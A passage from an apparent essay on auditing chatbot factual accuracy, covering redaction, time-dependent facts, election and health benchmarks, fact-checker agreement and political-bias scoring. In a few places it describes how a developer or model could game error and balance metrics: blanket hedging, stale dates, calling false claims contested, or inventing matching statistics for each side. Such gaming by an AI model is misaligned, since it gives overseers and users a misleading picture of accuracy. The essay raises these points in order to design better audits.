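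Other results suggest milder effects from redaction. Tests of the redaction tool *Redakto* (2026) found no substantial loss of usefulness for most texts. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), small judge models preferred answers to the unredacted prompt 75% to 80% of the time, but each test used at most 50 prompts. Neither result rules out serious damage to fact-checking, because a verdict can depend on a single redacted detail, such as the name of a town.

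Fact-checking should use placeholders for private details rather than realistic substitutes. A placeholder shows the grader that something is missing, whereas the grader can mistake a substitute such as "Glasgow" for the real detail. Realistic substitutes often work better for other purposes. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) trained software to recognise names, and it scored 0.656 after training on fake values and zero after training on redacted text.

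### Recovering the evidence

If a user's medication dose isn't written down anywhere, the only way to learn it is to ask the user, with their consent. Soon after the reply, the product could ask, "Is 50 mg your current dose?" and let the user answer yes, no or not sure. This reduces the user's privacy because the developer then holds a confirmed medical fact instead of a guess.

Users who consent will also differ from those who refuse. In an invented example, 10% of conversations concern health and have an 8% error rate, while the rest have a 2% rate, so the true overall rate is 2.6%. If 5% of the health users and 30% of the others consent, health makes up less than 2% of the sample, and the measured rate is 2.1%. Reweighting the sample by topic would fix this only if the health users who consented resembled those who refused. Excluding sensitive conversations produces a similar bias. *The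 Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over several messages, dropped every conversation in one public dataset that carried a flag for personal data. An audit that did the same would protect people but lose many of the claims discussed here.

In a secure environment, the grader and any human reviewers can work with the original text on the developer's systems, and only labels and totals leave. This is useful because redaction protects people less than it seems to. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an AI agent had been able to identify. After standard software removed names and similar details, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. Heavier rewriting cut that to between 0 and 7 but lost about a quarter of the information the researchers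 tracked. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a model could often infer a user's country and gender from cleaned logs, and recommended controlled access.

Private information can still leak from a secure environment. Staff may read intimate conversations, and a grader that searches the web for "tramadol sertraline GP Leeds" sends part of a user's conversation to a search company. The auditor can reduce the exposure from searches by using a stored copy of trusted pages instead, but that copy will lack recent ones. The sample also excludes users who have refused to share their chats.

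Structured placeholders suit reviewers who can't enter such an environment. The log would show "a town in England" instead of PLACE-1, and "aged 18 to 59" instead of a birthday. Keeping placeholders consistent also helps. On a reasoning test in Deußer and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each name had its own numbered placeholder and 0.52 when one generic marker replaced them all. But every detail that remains makes the user easier to identify. If a user has a rare disease and lives in a small town, there may be no safe version of the conversation, and the developer would have to drop it.

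Which details to keep depends on the claims, so the developer should extract the claims from the original text before de-identifying it. To check the prescription charge, a reviewer needs the country, the month, the patient's age band and any exemption, but not the town or the GP's name.

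## Facts that change over time

Claim (d), that a prescription item in England costs £9.90, is easy to check if the grader knows which day the claim is about. The charge rose from £9.35 to £9.65 for 2023/24, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS prescription charges frozen for second year in a row*. It rose again in May 2024, to £9.90, and has been frozen since. LBC's *Scrap prescription charges to help cost-of-living crisis, pharmacy leaders urge Government* confirms that it was still £9.90 in October 2026.

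The freeze can hide an assistant's failure to check for changes. An assistant that learned the charge in the summer of 2024 and never looked it up again would still have been right in October 2026. If the Chancellor abolished the charge, as the pharmacists want, the same assistant would be wrong from the day the change took effect.

### Which date decides the label

Four dates can affect the verdict on a claim like this:

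- The date the claim is about. "An item costs £9.90" refers to the present, while "an item cost £9.35 in 2022/23" names its own period.
- The date of the reply.
- The date of the evidence. A page's publication date can differ from the period it describes. The government announced the charge for 2026/27 on 21 November 2025, more than four months before that year began.
- The date of grading.

Suppose an assistant's training data end on 31 December 2023, and it has no web search. It tells one user on 20 April 2024 and another on 10 May 2024 that "a prescription item in England costs £9.65". The charge rises to £9.90 on 1 May, between the two replies, and a grader checks both on 10 June. The labels depend on the rule:

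| The grader uses the charge on | Reply of 20 April | Reply of 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| the last day of the training data | True | True |
| the day of the reply | True | False |
| the day of grading | False | False |

The day of the reply is the best date for judging an answer, because that is when the user relies on it. Someone who read "£9.65" on 20 April and went straight to the pharmacy paid £9.65. Using the last day of the training data would count the reply of 10 May as correct, although its reader would pay 25 pence more than expected and could not have known how old the assistant's information was.

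Checking claims against the facts on the day of grading makes the error rate depend on the auditor's schedule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims concern facts that each change once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year. If the auditor waits three months, about 25 of those facts will have changed, and an assistant that made no mistakes will appear to have an error rate of 2.5%. Waiting can also hide mistakes. A reply that gave the charge as £9.90 on 20 April was wrong, but would look right in June.

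If the conversation gives a date for what the user is asking about, the right answer depends on that date rather than the date of the reply. The user in Leeds asked what the prescription "will" cost. If the user had added on 20 April 2024 that the GP would write it in mid-May, the right answer would have been £9.90.

The rule also depends on what was true that day, not on what anyone knew. No assistant can report a change before the news is out, which is a good reason not to call the error negligent in the sense that Evans and colleagues proposed, but the user still received a false statement. The assistant could have avoided the error by writing "£9.65 as of December 2023", which stays true. An auditor should count such dated answers separately, or a developer could lower its error rate by attaching an old date to everything.

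### The same 22 questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started to test how chatbots handle changing facts. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, is the first report from its AI benchmark. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. People marked the answers, up to 7,700 in total, by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

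Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented old information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

TRT Haber describes several of the errors:

- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
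- Several chatbots gave an asylum support rate of £8.86 a week, which a rate of £9.95 had replaced in June 2025.
- On 4 August, Gemini put the number of migrants who arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 at 12,210. It had apparently taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who arrived on 1 August.

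A grader could easily miss all three. Old pages about Starmer's government and the £8.86 rate stay online and seem to support the answers. In the third case, both of Gemini's inputs were right, so a grader that checked only the inputs and the arithmetic would approve the result. An auditor can measure how often a grader accepts outdated claims by planting claims with known end dates, such as a £9.65 prescription charge in a reply dated after 1 May 2024.

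Full Fact's daily testing also showed that some answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, several chatbots gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. (The women's team won the European Championship in 2025.) A single test of any of these chatbots could have missed the error.

A stable answer can still become wrong when the facts change. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer to the same question over time. By that definition, a chatbot that named Starmer every day from June to September would have been consistent, but it would have been wrong from the day Burnham took over. The reference answers need start and end dates so that a correct update doesn't count as an inconsistency.

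Like other benchmarks, this one can't provide an error rate for live traffic.

### Claims in breaking news

A photograph is real or fake from the moment it appears, but good evidence about it may take days to emerge. In February 2026, before its benchmark began, Full Fact started a separate trial with claims of this kind. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and again after publication.

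In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT misidentified a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences. The count does not give an error rate, and the questions were unusually hard because they were about claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate.

Publishing a fact check often improved the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer afterwards. One Gemini model and Grok used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. Grok also corrected its answer about a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then gave an answer that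 included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

A grader with web search depends on the same pages as the assistant. It might have approved the false answer on the day the Ryanair picture appeared, but a week later it could have found the fact-check. Similarly, an auditor who replayed February's questions in August would give the model articles that didn't exist when users asked, and would probably find fewer errors than those users encountered.

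### Voting deadlines and the argument over developer interfaces

Some facts depend on both date and place. Wales abolished prescription charges in 2007, Northern Ireland in 2010 and Scotland in 2011, so "NHS prescriptions are free" became true in a different year in each. American voting rules are even harder to check, because they differ between states and the deadlines change with every election.

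NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots conducted for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. IFPG judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave online and postal registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

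Results for individual chatbots varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or out of date on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a study by the start-up Forum AI, in which almost 40% of answers to questions about the same election contained at least one factual error. IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. The two groups used different questions and sets of models, and may have defined errors differently, so the gap doesn't show that either was careless. Both found that voting procedures are a weak spot. In one of Forum AI's examples, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, 3 November, as the last day to request a postal ballot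 in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its test through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model without the consumer app. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface in an internal study and found similar results.

Developers have been raising this objection for years. In February 2024, Meta complained that researchers had tested Llama 2, a model for developers, instead of the Meta AI product that the public used, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about Full Fact's breaking-news trial. Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims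 when it retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results. Full Fact's articles were presumably online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered users before the articles were published.

The objection to testing a model without web search is strongest for facts that change, because the model can't know about a deadline set after its training ended. Sampling real conversations avoids this objection, because each reply comes from the product, with whatever model, search tool and safeguards the user had that day.

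### Preserving what was true at the time

To apply the time-of-reply rule, a grader needs to know when the assistant replied, so the extractor should put a date into each claim. It would rewrite the April reply as "On 20 April 2024, the standard charge for a prescription item in England was £9.65." This fails when the extractor picks the wrong date. It may use the date of the first message for a reply sent three weeks later, attach the reply date to a statement about the past, or misread "last year". If the dates in a de-identified log have been shifted, every date the extractor adds would be wrong.

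Evidence also disappears when publishers update their pages. A price list usually shows only the current price, and an election office may replace October's deadlines with those for the next vote. Archived copies, or snapshots, partly solve this. The developer can save the pages the assistant retrieved, and the auditor can save others the same day or look for old versions in a public web archive. But if an archive has copies of a price list only from 3 April and 20 May, and the price changed in between, the auditor would need a dated announcement to find out when. A snapshot also preserves any mistakes on the page, so a grader that sees only the pages the assistant used will tend to repeat the assistant's errors.

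Another remedy is to restrict the grader's search to pages published by the day of the reply. Later information can still get through, because a search engine may date a page by its first publication even if the owner has edited it since. For example, a page from 2019 that now shows the £9.90 charge would pass a filter set to April 2024, and the grader might then label the correct £9.65 false. A grader model trained in 2026 may also have learned the newer charge during training, and filtering the search won't remove that knowledge.

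A strict cut-off by publication date also excludes good evidence. Full Fact's article on the Ryanair picture appeared after the false answers, so the cut-off would exclude the best proof that they were false. Filtering by the period a page describes makes more sense. The auditor could then use a later investigation of an earlier photograph, but not an undated page showing "the current charge", unless they had a copy from around the day of the reply.

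Grading a reply within hours avoids many of these difficulties, because the live web will usually still show the right price, deadline or prime minister. But it works badly for events that the first reports get wrong. Before the midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools about an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate, and Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, AFP tried again and found the tools citing the fact-checkers. Microsoft defended Copilot by saying that little reliable information had been available at the time of the first test. That may excuse the answer, but it doesn't make it true. A reply saying that no reliable source had confirmed the allegation would have been accurate in both tests.

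An auditor can get most of the benefit of both approaches by saving the evidence and grading immediately, then grading claims about recent events again a month later. The later label should replace the earlier one only if the new evidence concerns what was true on the day of the reply. The share of labels that change would show how reliable same-day grading of news is. Grading twice costs more and delays the certificate. The auditor also has to announce a closing date in advance, because official figures can be revised for years and a developer would always have a reason to wait for the next revision.

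## Contested questions

Claim (e), that British doctors prescribe opioids too readily, combines a statement about what doctors do with a judgement about what they should do. A checker can test the statement by comparing prescription records, such as the number of patients who receive tramadol, with a standard. In 2016 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised doctors not to offer opioids for chronic low back pain. "British doctors prescribe opioids for chronic low back pain, against NICE's advice" is therefore a factual claim, which an extractor misses if it drops (e) as opinion.

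The word "too" expresses a judgement, because two doctors could accept the same figures for pain relief and dependence and still disagree about whether the relief was worth it. The guideline doesn't settle their disagreement, because the committee that wrote it also had to weigh relief against harm.

### Four kinds of dispute

People dispute statements for different reasons, and the reason determines whether a checker can label the statement true or false:

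- Unsettled evidence: "A high national debt slows economic growth." Slow growth also adds to debt, and economists disagree about how much of the link runs each way. The statement is either true or false, but nobody can yet show which, so it is unresolved.
- Values: "For back pain, tramadol does more harm than good." This reads like a medical finding, but it depends on how much dependence one would accept for how much relief. A checker can label it only if the answer is the same for every reasonable weighting.
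- Definitions: "People who take tramadol for months become addicted." Many people have withdrawal symptoms when they stop, while far fewer take the drug compulsively despite the harm it does them. A checker can label the claim once it is clear which of these the assistant meant.
- Public controversy over settled evidence: "The 2020 US presidential election was stolen." Millions of Americans believe this, but courts, recounts and audits found no fraud that could have changed the result. The claim is false.

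The amount of public argument over a claim is a poor guide to whether the facts are really in dispute. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of three American fact-checking organisations, which agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt, although politicians fought over both. Developers also have a reason to label false claims as contested, since those claims then stop counting as errors.

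### How often professional fact-checkers agree

An auditor could use professional fact-checkers' verdicts as reference labels if fact-checkers reliably agreed with each other, and some studies suggest that they do. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from advertisements in 2008 and 2012, and reports agreement of 95% to 100% between organisations. But according to Poynter (2017), Michelle Amazeen, who studied advertisements from those campaigns, counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict.

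Fact-checkers agree less when researchers keep degrees of accuracy separate instead of merging them. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact, whose ratings run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", with The Washington Post's Fact Checker, which awards up to four "Pinocchios". The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

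A draft of Lim's study reported that two organisations had given "completely opposite" ratings to 14 of 70 statements. Poynter pointed out that in no case had one organisation rated a claim entirely true and the other rated it entirely false. Lim had cut each rating scale in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the cut counted as opposites. A grader that can answer only "true" or "false" has the same problem with every partly true claim.

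Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in the two organisations' ratings of Donald Trump's statements during his first term. Across 109 statements, the correlation between their severity ratings was 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but the Post's Pinocchio ratings for those PolitiFact rated "Half True" looked nearly random. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. That is reassuring, though the Post may never have checked some of the other 63.

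In the largest of these comparisons, Lee and colleagues matched 749 claims checked by Snopes with claims checked by PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then looked for the reason behind each of the other 228 differences:

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| The two rating scales don't match | 98 |
| The organisations emphasised different things | 59 |
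| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation checked before the evidence was in | 13 |
| Real conflict | 1 |

Snopes and PolitiFact conflicted on only one of 749 claims. It concerned a column by the politician Ben Carson, who wanted to deport "anyone" caught in voter fraud. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could mean any American. But an auditor has to give each claim a single label, and the two organisations can choose different labels without either making a mistake. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up.

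Published verdicts also overstate how often fact-checkers would agree on ordinary claims, because fact-checkers mostly choose doubtful ones. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, calculated that 39 organisations had rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true. With so few claims rated true, two organisations would often agree by chance.

Fact-checkers agree less often when somebody else chooses the claims. In *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), fact-checkers rated 100 posts that users of the social network X had asked chatbots to check, and agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version with 188 posts and three fact-checkers, who agreed 59.3% of the time. The chatbot Grok agreed with a fact-checker almost as often, at 57.9%.

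The test closest to an audit of chatbots comes from Forum AI, the start-up behind one of the election studies. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to label claims from AI answers to political questions. The specialists' agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, and they mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and specialists could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" required.

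For contested claims, NewsBench's rule is to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicts the claim, and "true" otherwise, even where there is legitimate disagreement. Under that rule, "a high national debt slows growth" and "a high national debt does not slow growth" could both be labelled "true". Labelling both "unresolved" avoids the contradiction but leaves more claims unresolved.

### Community Notes

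On X, volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so X displays a note only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful, as Twitter (X's former name) explained. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same principle.

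In simplified form, the software predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The software infers f_u and f_n, the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, from past ratings. The term i_n is the note's appeal after allowing for people's tendency to favour their own side. If only one side likes a note, f_u × f_n accounts for most of its support and i_n stays low. X displays notes whose i_n is high enough.

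Crowdsourced notes on X can be very accurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports on a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of them accurate.

Coverage is much worse. More than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 never appeared publicly, according to a study reported by Fortune (2025). Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026 and found a displayed note on 3.3% of them. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X's rules don't allow it to display them. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of a note as a sign that a claim is true.

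The rule fails most often where an auditor would most want help. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two. The notes that failed to win enough agreement included some on false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Organised voting can also remove a note. An influencer who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event" asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down the correction, which disappeared after a surge of "unhelpful" ratings.

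If a note needs agreement across political camps, one camp can block a true note, and a false one can get through if both camps share the mistake. Such agreement is evidence that a note persuades people with different politics, which is useful for a social network but doesn't establish that the note is true.

Displayed notes are also becoming a less independent check on AI. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18.0% of their notes reached display, more than double the rate for human writers. An auditor who tested a grader against displayed notes would partly be comparing one AI system with another.

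### The case for following expert consensus

Instead of a politically mixed crowd, an auditor could follow the specialists. The argument runs as follows:

1. The claim has a factual answer, which evidence could in principle settle.
2. Specialists who have studied the evidence are more likely to be right than an auditor, a grader or the public.
3. If many specialists reach the same conclusion independently, they are less likely to be wrong than any one of them.
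4. An auditor can find out what specialists think without choosing the ones who give a preferred answer.
5. The consensus is therefore the most accurate label available, and the auditor should use it.

Expert agreement works well as ground truth for the stolen-election claim, but not for the claim that British doctors prescribe opioids too readily. If 90% of pain specialists agreed with the opioid claim, their answers would reflect their values as well as their knowledge, and the question has no purely factual answer.

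It is easy to rely too much on the assumption that specialists judge independently. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three rely on the same review article, the majority is right only as often as the article, and adding more specialists who rely on it would not improve accuracy.

Expert consensus on opioids once misled people. In 1997, two American pain societies issued a joint consensus statement that described the risk of addiction in patients treated for pain as low. By 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was warning of serious risks, including addiction, and advising doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain. An auditor who followed the 1997 statement would have marked an accurate warning about addiction as false. The auditor might not have done better by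 ignoring specialists, since an outsider had no reliable way to tell in advance that the statement was wrong. But the case shows that a consensus label needs a date and a named source, so that somebody can find it and correct it later.

Some questions have no expert consensus, such as how national debt affects economic growth. An answer to such a question is best labeled "unresolved" rather than judged against the majority view in a poll of economists, because a 55–45 split gives little reason to call the minority's answer an error.

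It can also be unclear who speaks for the specialists. In November 2025, the CDC changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, although large studies in several countries had found no link. An auditor who followed the national health agency would have had to relabel the claim even though the evidence had not changed. A better rule would require agreement among bodies in several countries that publish their evidence, and would name those bodies before anyone saw the assistant's replies. Somebody still has to choose them, so Evans and colleagues' worry about the power to decide what counts as true still applies.

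### Checking who said what

An auditor can avoid some disputes by checking only attributed statements. "NICE advises against offering opioids for chronic low back pain" can be checked against the guideline, whether or not the auditor agrees with the advice. Assistants can get such statements wrong. In its trial with breaking news, Full Fact found that one Gemini model had invented statements by City of York Council about flag displays. Grok wrongly said that the political party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

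An accurate attribution can still pass on a falsehood. A reply that said only "According to the CDC, it is not an evidence-based claim that vaccines do not cause autism" would have quoted the CDC's website correctly but misled the parent who asked. A developer could also lower its error rate by training a model to put "some experts say" before every claim. An auditor who accepts attributed statements should therefore also check whether the reply leaves out evidence that would change the reader's conclusion.

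Another option is to check whether a reply describes the disagreement fairly. For (e), a fair reply might give the prescribing figures and NICE's advice, then explain that doctors weigh pain relief and dependence differently. Parts of such a description are ordinary factual claims. For example, "Most economists agree that debt slows growth" is false if economists are evenly split, even though the effect of debt remains unresolved. Checking these claims doesn't show whether the reply gives each side suitable space, which developers have started to measure for politics.

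### Why balance and truth need separate scores

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests written from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

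A model that invented an equal number of statistics for each side could do very well on this test, because its two essays would match. An honest model could lose points on a topic where the evidence favours one side, because its two essays would differ in the strength of their evidence. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be accurate as well as even-handed, but this score doesn't measure accuracy.

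Graders also sometimes disagree about balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs of replies, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers about 500 questions, with each of 100 topics phrased from five political angles. The grader looks for five faults:

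- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI notes that a reply can be biased even when each of its facts is correct. One form of bias it identifies is one-sided coverage, which a grader can judge only after separating real disputes from settled ones. A grader that mistook the stolen-election claim for a legitimate view would penalise a model for rejecting it.

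OpenAI applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles them.

NewsBench (2026) scores truth and balance separately on the same replies. Wilde and colleagues tested four models with web search on 3,135 political prompts. The last column shows ratings of the sources the replies cited.

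| Model | Replies judged neutral | Replies with no false claim | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 |

ChatGPT was the most accurate of the four chatbots but ranked only third for neutrality. Claude had the best sources, but about two in five of its replies contained a false claim. Using the neutrality score as a proxy for accuracy would have placed Claude well above ChatGPT.

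The accuracy column calls for some caution because the judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that ranked first, and may share some of its misconceptions. The judge also rejected many claims that the specialists had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of those rejections and found that 60% were correct or involved ambiguous claims, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

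The specialists agreed far more about neutrality (an alpha of 0.72) than about whether claims were true (0.39). They judged neutrality using a detailed flowchart with rules for loaded questions and requests to argue one side. Their high agreement shows that they applied the flowchart consistently, but Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could set its boundaries differently. The full version is proprietary, so outsiders can't check where those boundaries are.

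## Claims that only specialists can judge

Of the five statements in the sertraline reply, (b) looks most like a textbook fact. It says that taking tramadol with sertraline raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, and a general annotator can confirm the direction of that effect in minutes from the MHRA's training page.

But the patient asked whether the combination is safe, and that depends on how large the risk is. The published estimate averages over many serotonin-raising drugs and doesn't compare people who take this pair with people who take sertraline alone. Whether the extra risk should change the GP's plan also depends on the doses, the patient's age and other medicines, and how bad the pain is. A pharmacist can weigh these factors, but an annotator with a search engine might find warnings on some pages but not on others, and would have no good way to decide which to trust.

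An auditor can therefore have an ordinary grader check claims about the direction of an effect, and send claims about its size or its relevance to one patient to specialists. The specialists' verdicts become the reference labels, so it matters how often specialists agree with each other and how often they are wrong.

### How often experts agree about AI answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. Doctors judged whether replies met specific criteria, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, nearly all graded by two doctors, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

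Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. The doctors marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36.

The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time on the measure that HealthBench's developers used. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for one more doctor. It doesn't show that either the grader or the doctors were right. (OpenAI still uses the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes HealthBench scores, which the company had to revise within weeks because it had misconfigured the test.)

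Graders disagreed more often when a prompt lacked information than when the medical knowledge was uncertain. A separate panel of doctors had tagged many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, and on 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreement had other causes. Still, the result fits the example of the patient in Leeds, who never gave a dose. Two pharmacists may disagree about that reply because they make different assumptions about the patient.

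Many HealthBench criteria concern what a good reply should do, so doctors may agree more on plain medical facts. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, two reviewers checked 432 answers about heart failure against a 2022 clinical guideline and other evidence. They reached a kappa of 0.84 on whether an answer contained a hallucination. A guideline settles many points on which doctors might otherwise differ, but reviewers who rely on it will share any mistake in it.

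High overall agreement can hide low agreement about errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of research papers, some written by human reviewers and some by AI. Two scientists independently rated each of 908 criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the large share of correct criticisms and prefer another statistic, which gives 0.82. The low kappa still matters for auditors because they are looking for false claims, and on this evidence specialists agree least about those. Together, the two figures imply that both scientists called the same criticism incorrect in at most 4% of cases, while only one did so in 14%.

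### The BMJ Open audit and its choice of questions

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 prompts to each of five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. HealthDay (2026) reports the results, which appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

Those figures are not a general error rate for health questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and that they acknowledge this may have overstated the problem. They also counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. An answer could fail by leaving something out, or by giving weak evidence the same standing as strong evidence,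 even if every claim in it was true. All five chatbots also have newer versions now.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts from each field rated the 50 answers in that field. Because different experts rated each subject, some of the gap between subjects could come from stricter nutritionists rather than worse advice. Having every expert also rate a few of the same answers would have separated the two explanations.

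Law also has easy and hard checks. A clerk can find out whether a court decision exists, but it usually takes a lawyer to say whether the decision supports an argument. The person who reviewed HalluHard's legal verdicts agreed with the automatic judge less often on content than on references, as one would expect if content needs more judgement. That review can't show how often two lawyers would agree, because a single reviewer checked existing verdicts.

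Experts can also tell when they are rating a machine. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared doctors' and a chatbot's answers to real questions about drug treatment. Three evaluators each identified the chatbot's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the doctors'. An evaluator who distrusts AI, or is impressed by it, can therefore apply a different standard without meaning to. An audit can reduce this bias by showing experts short, separate claims instead of whole replies.

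### Mistakes in expert-written answer keys

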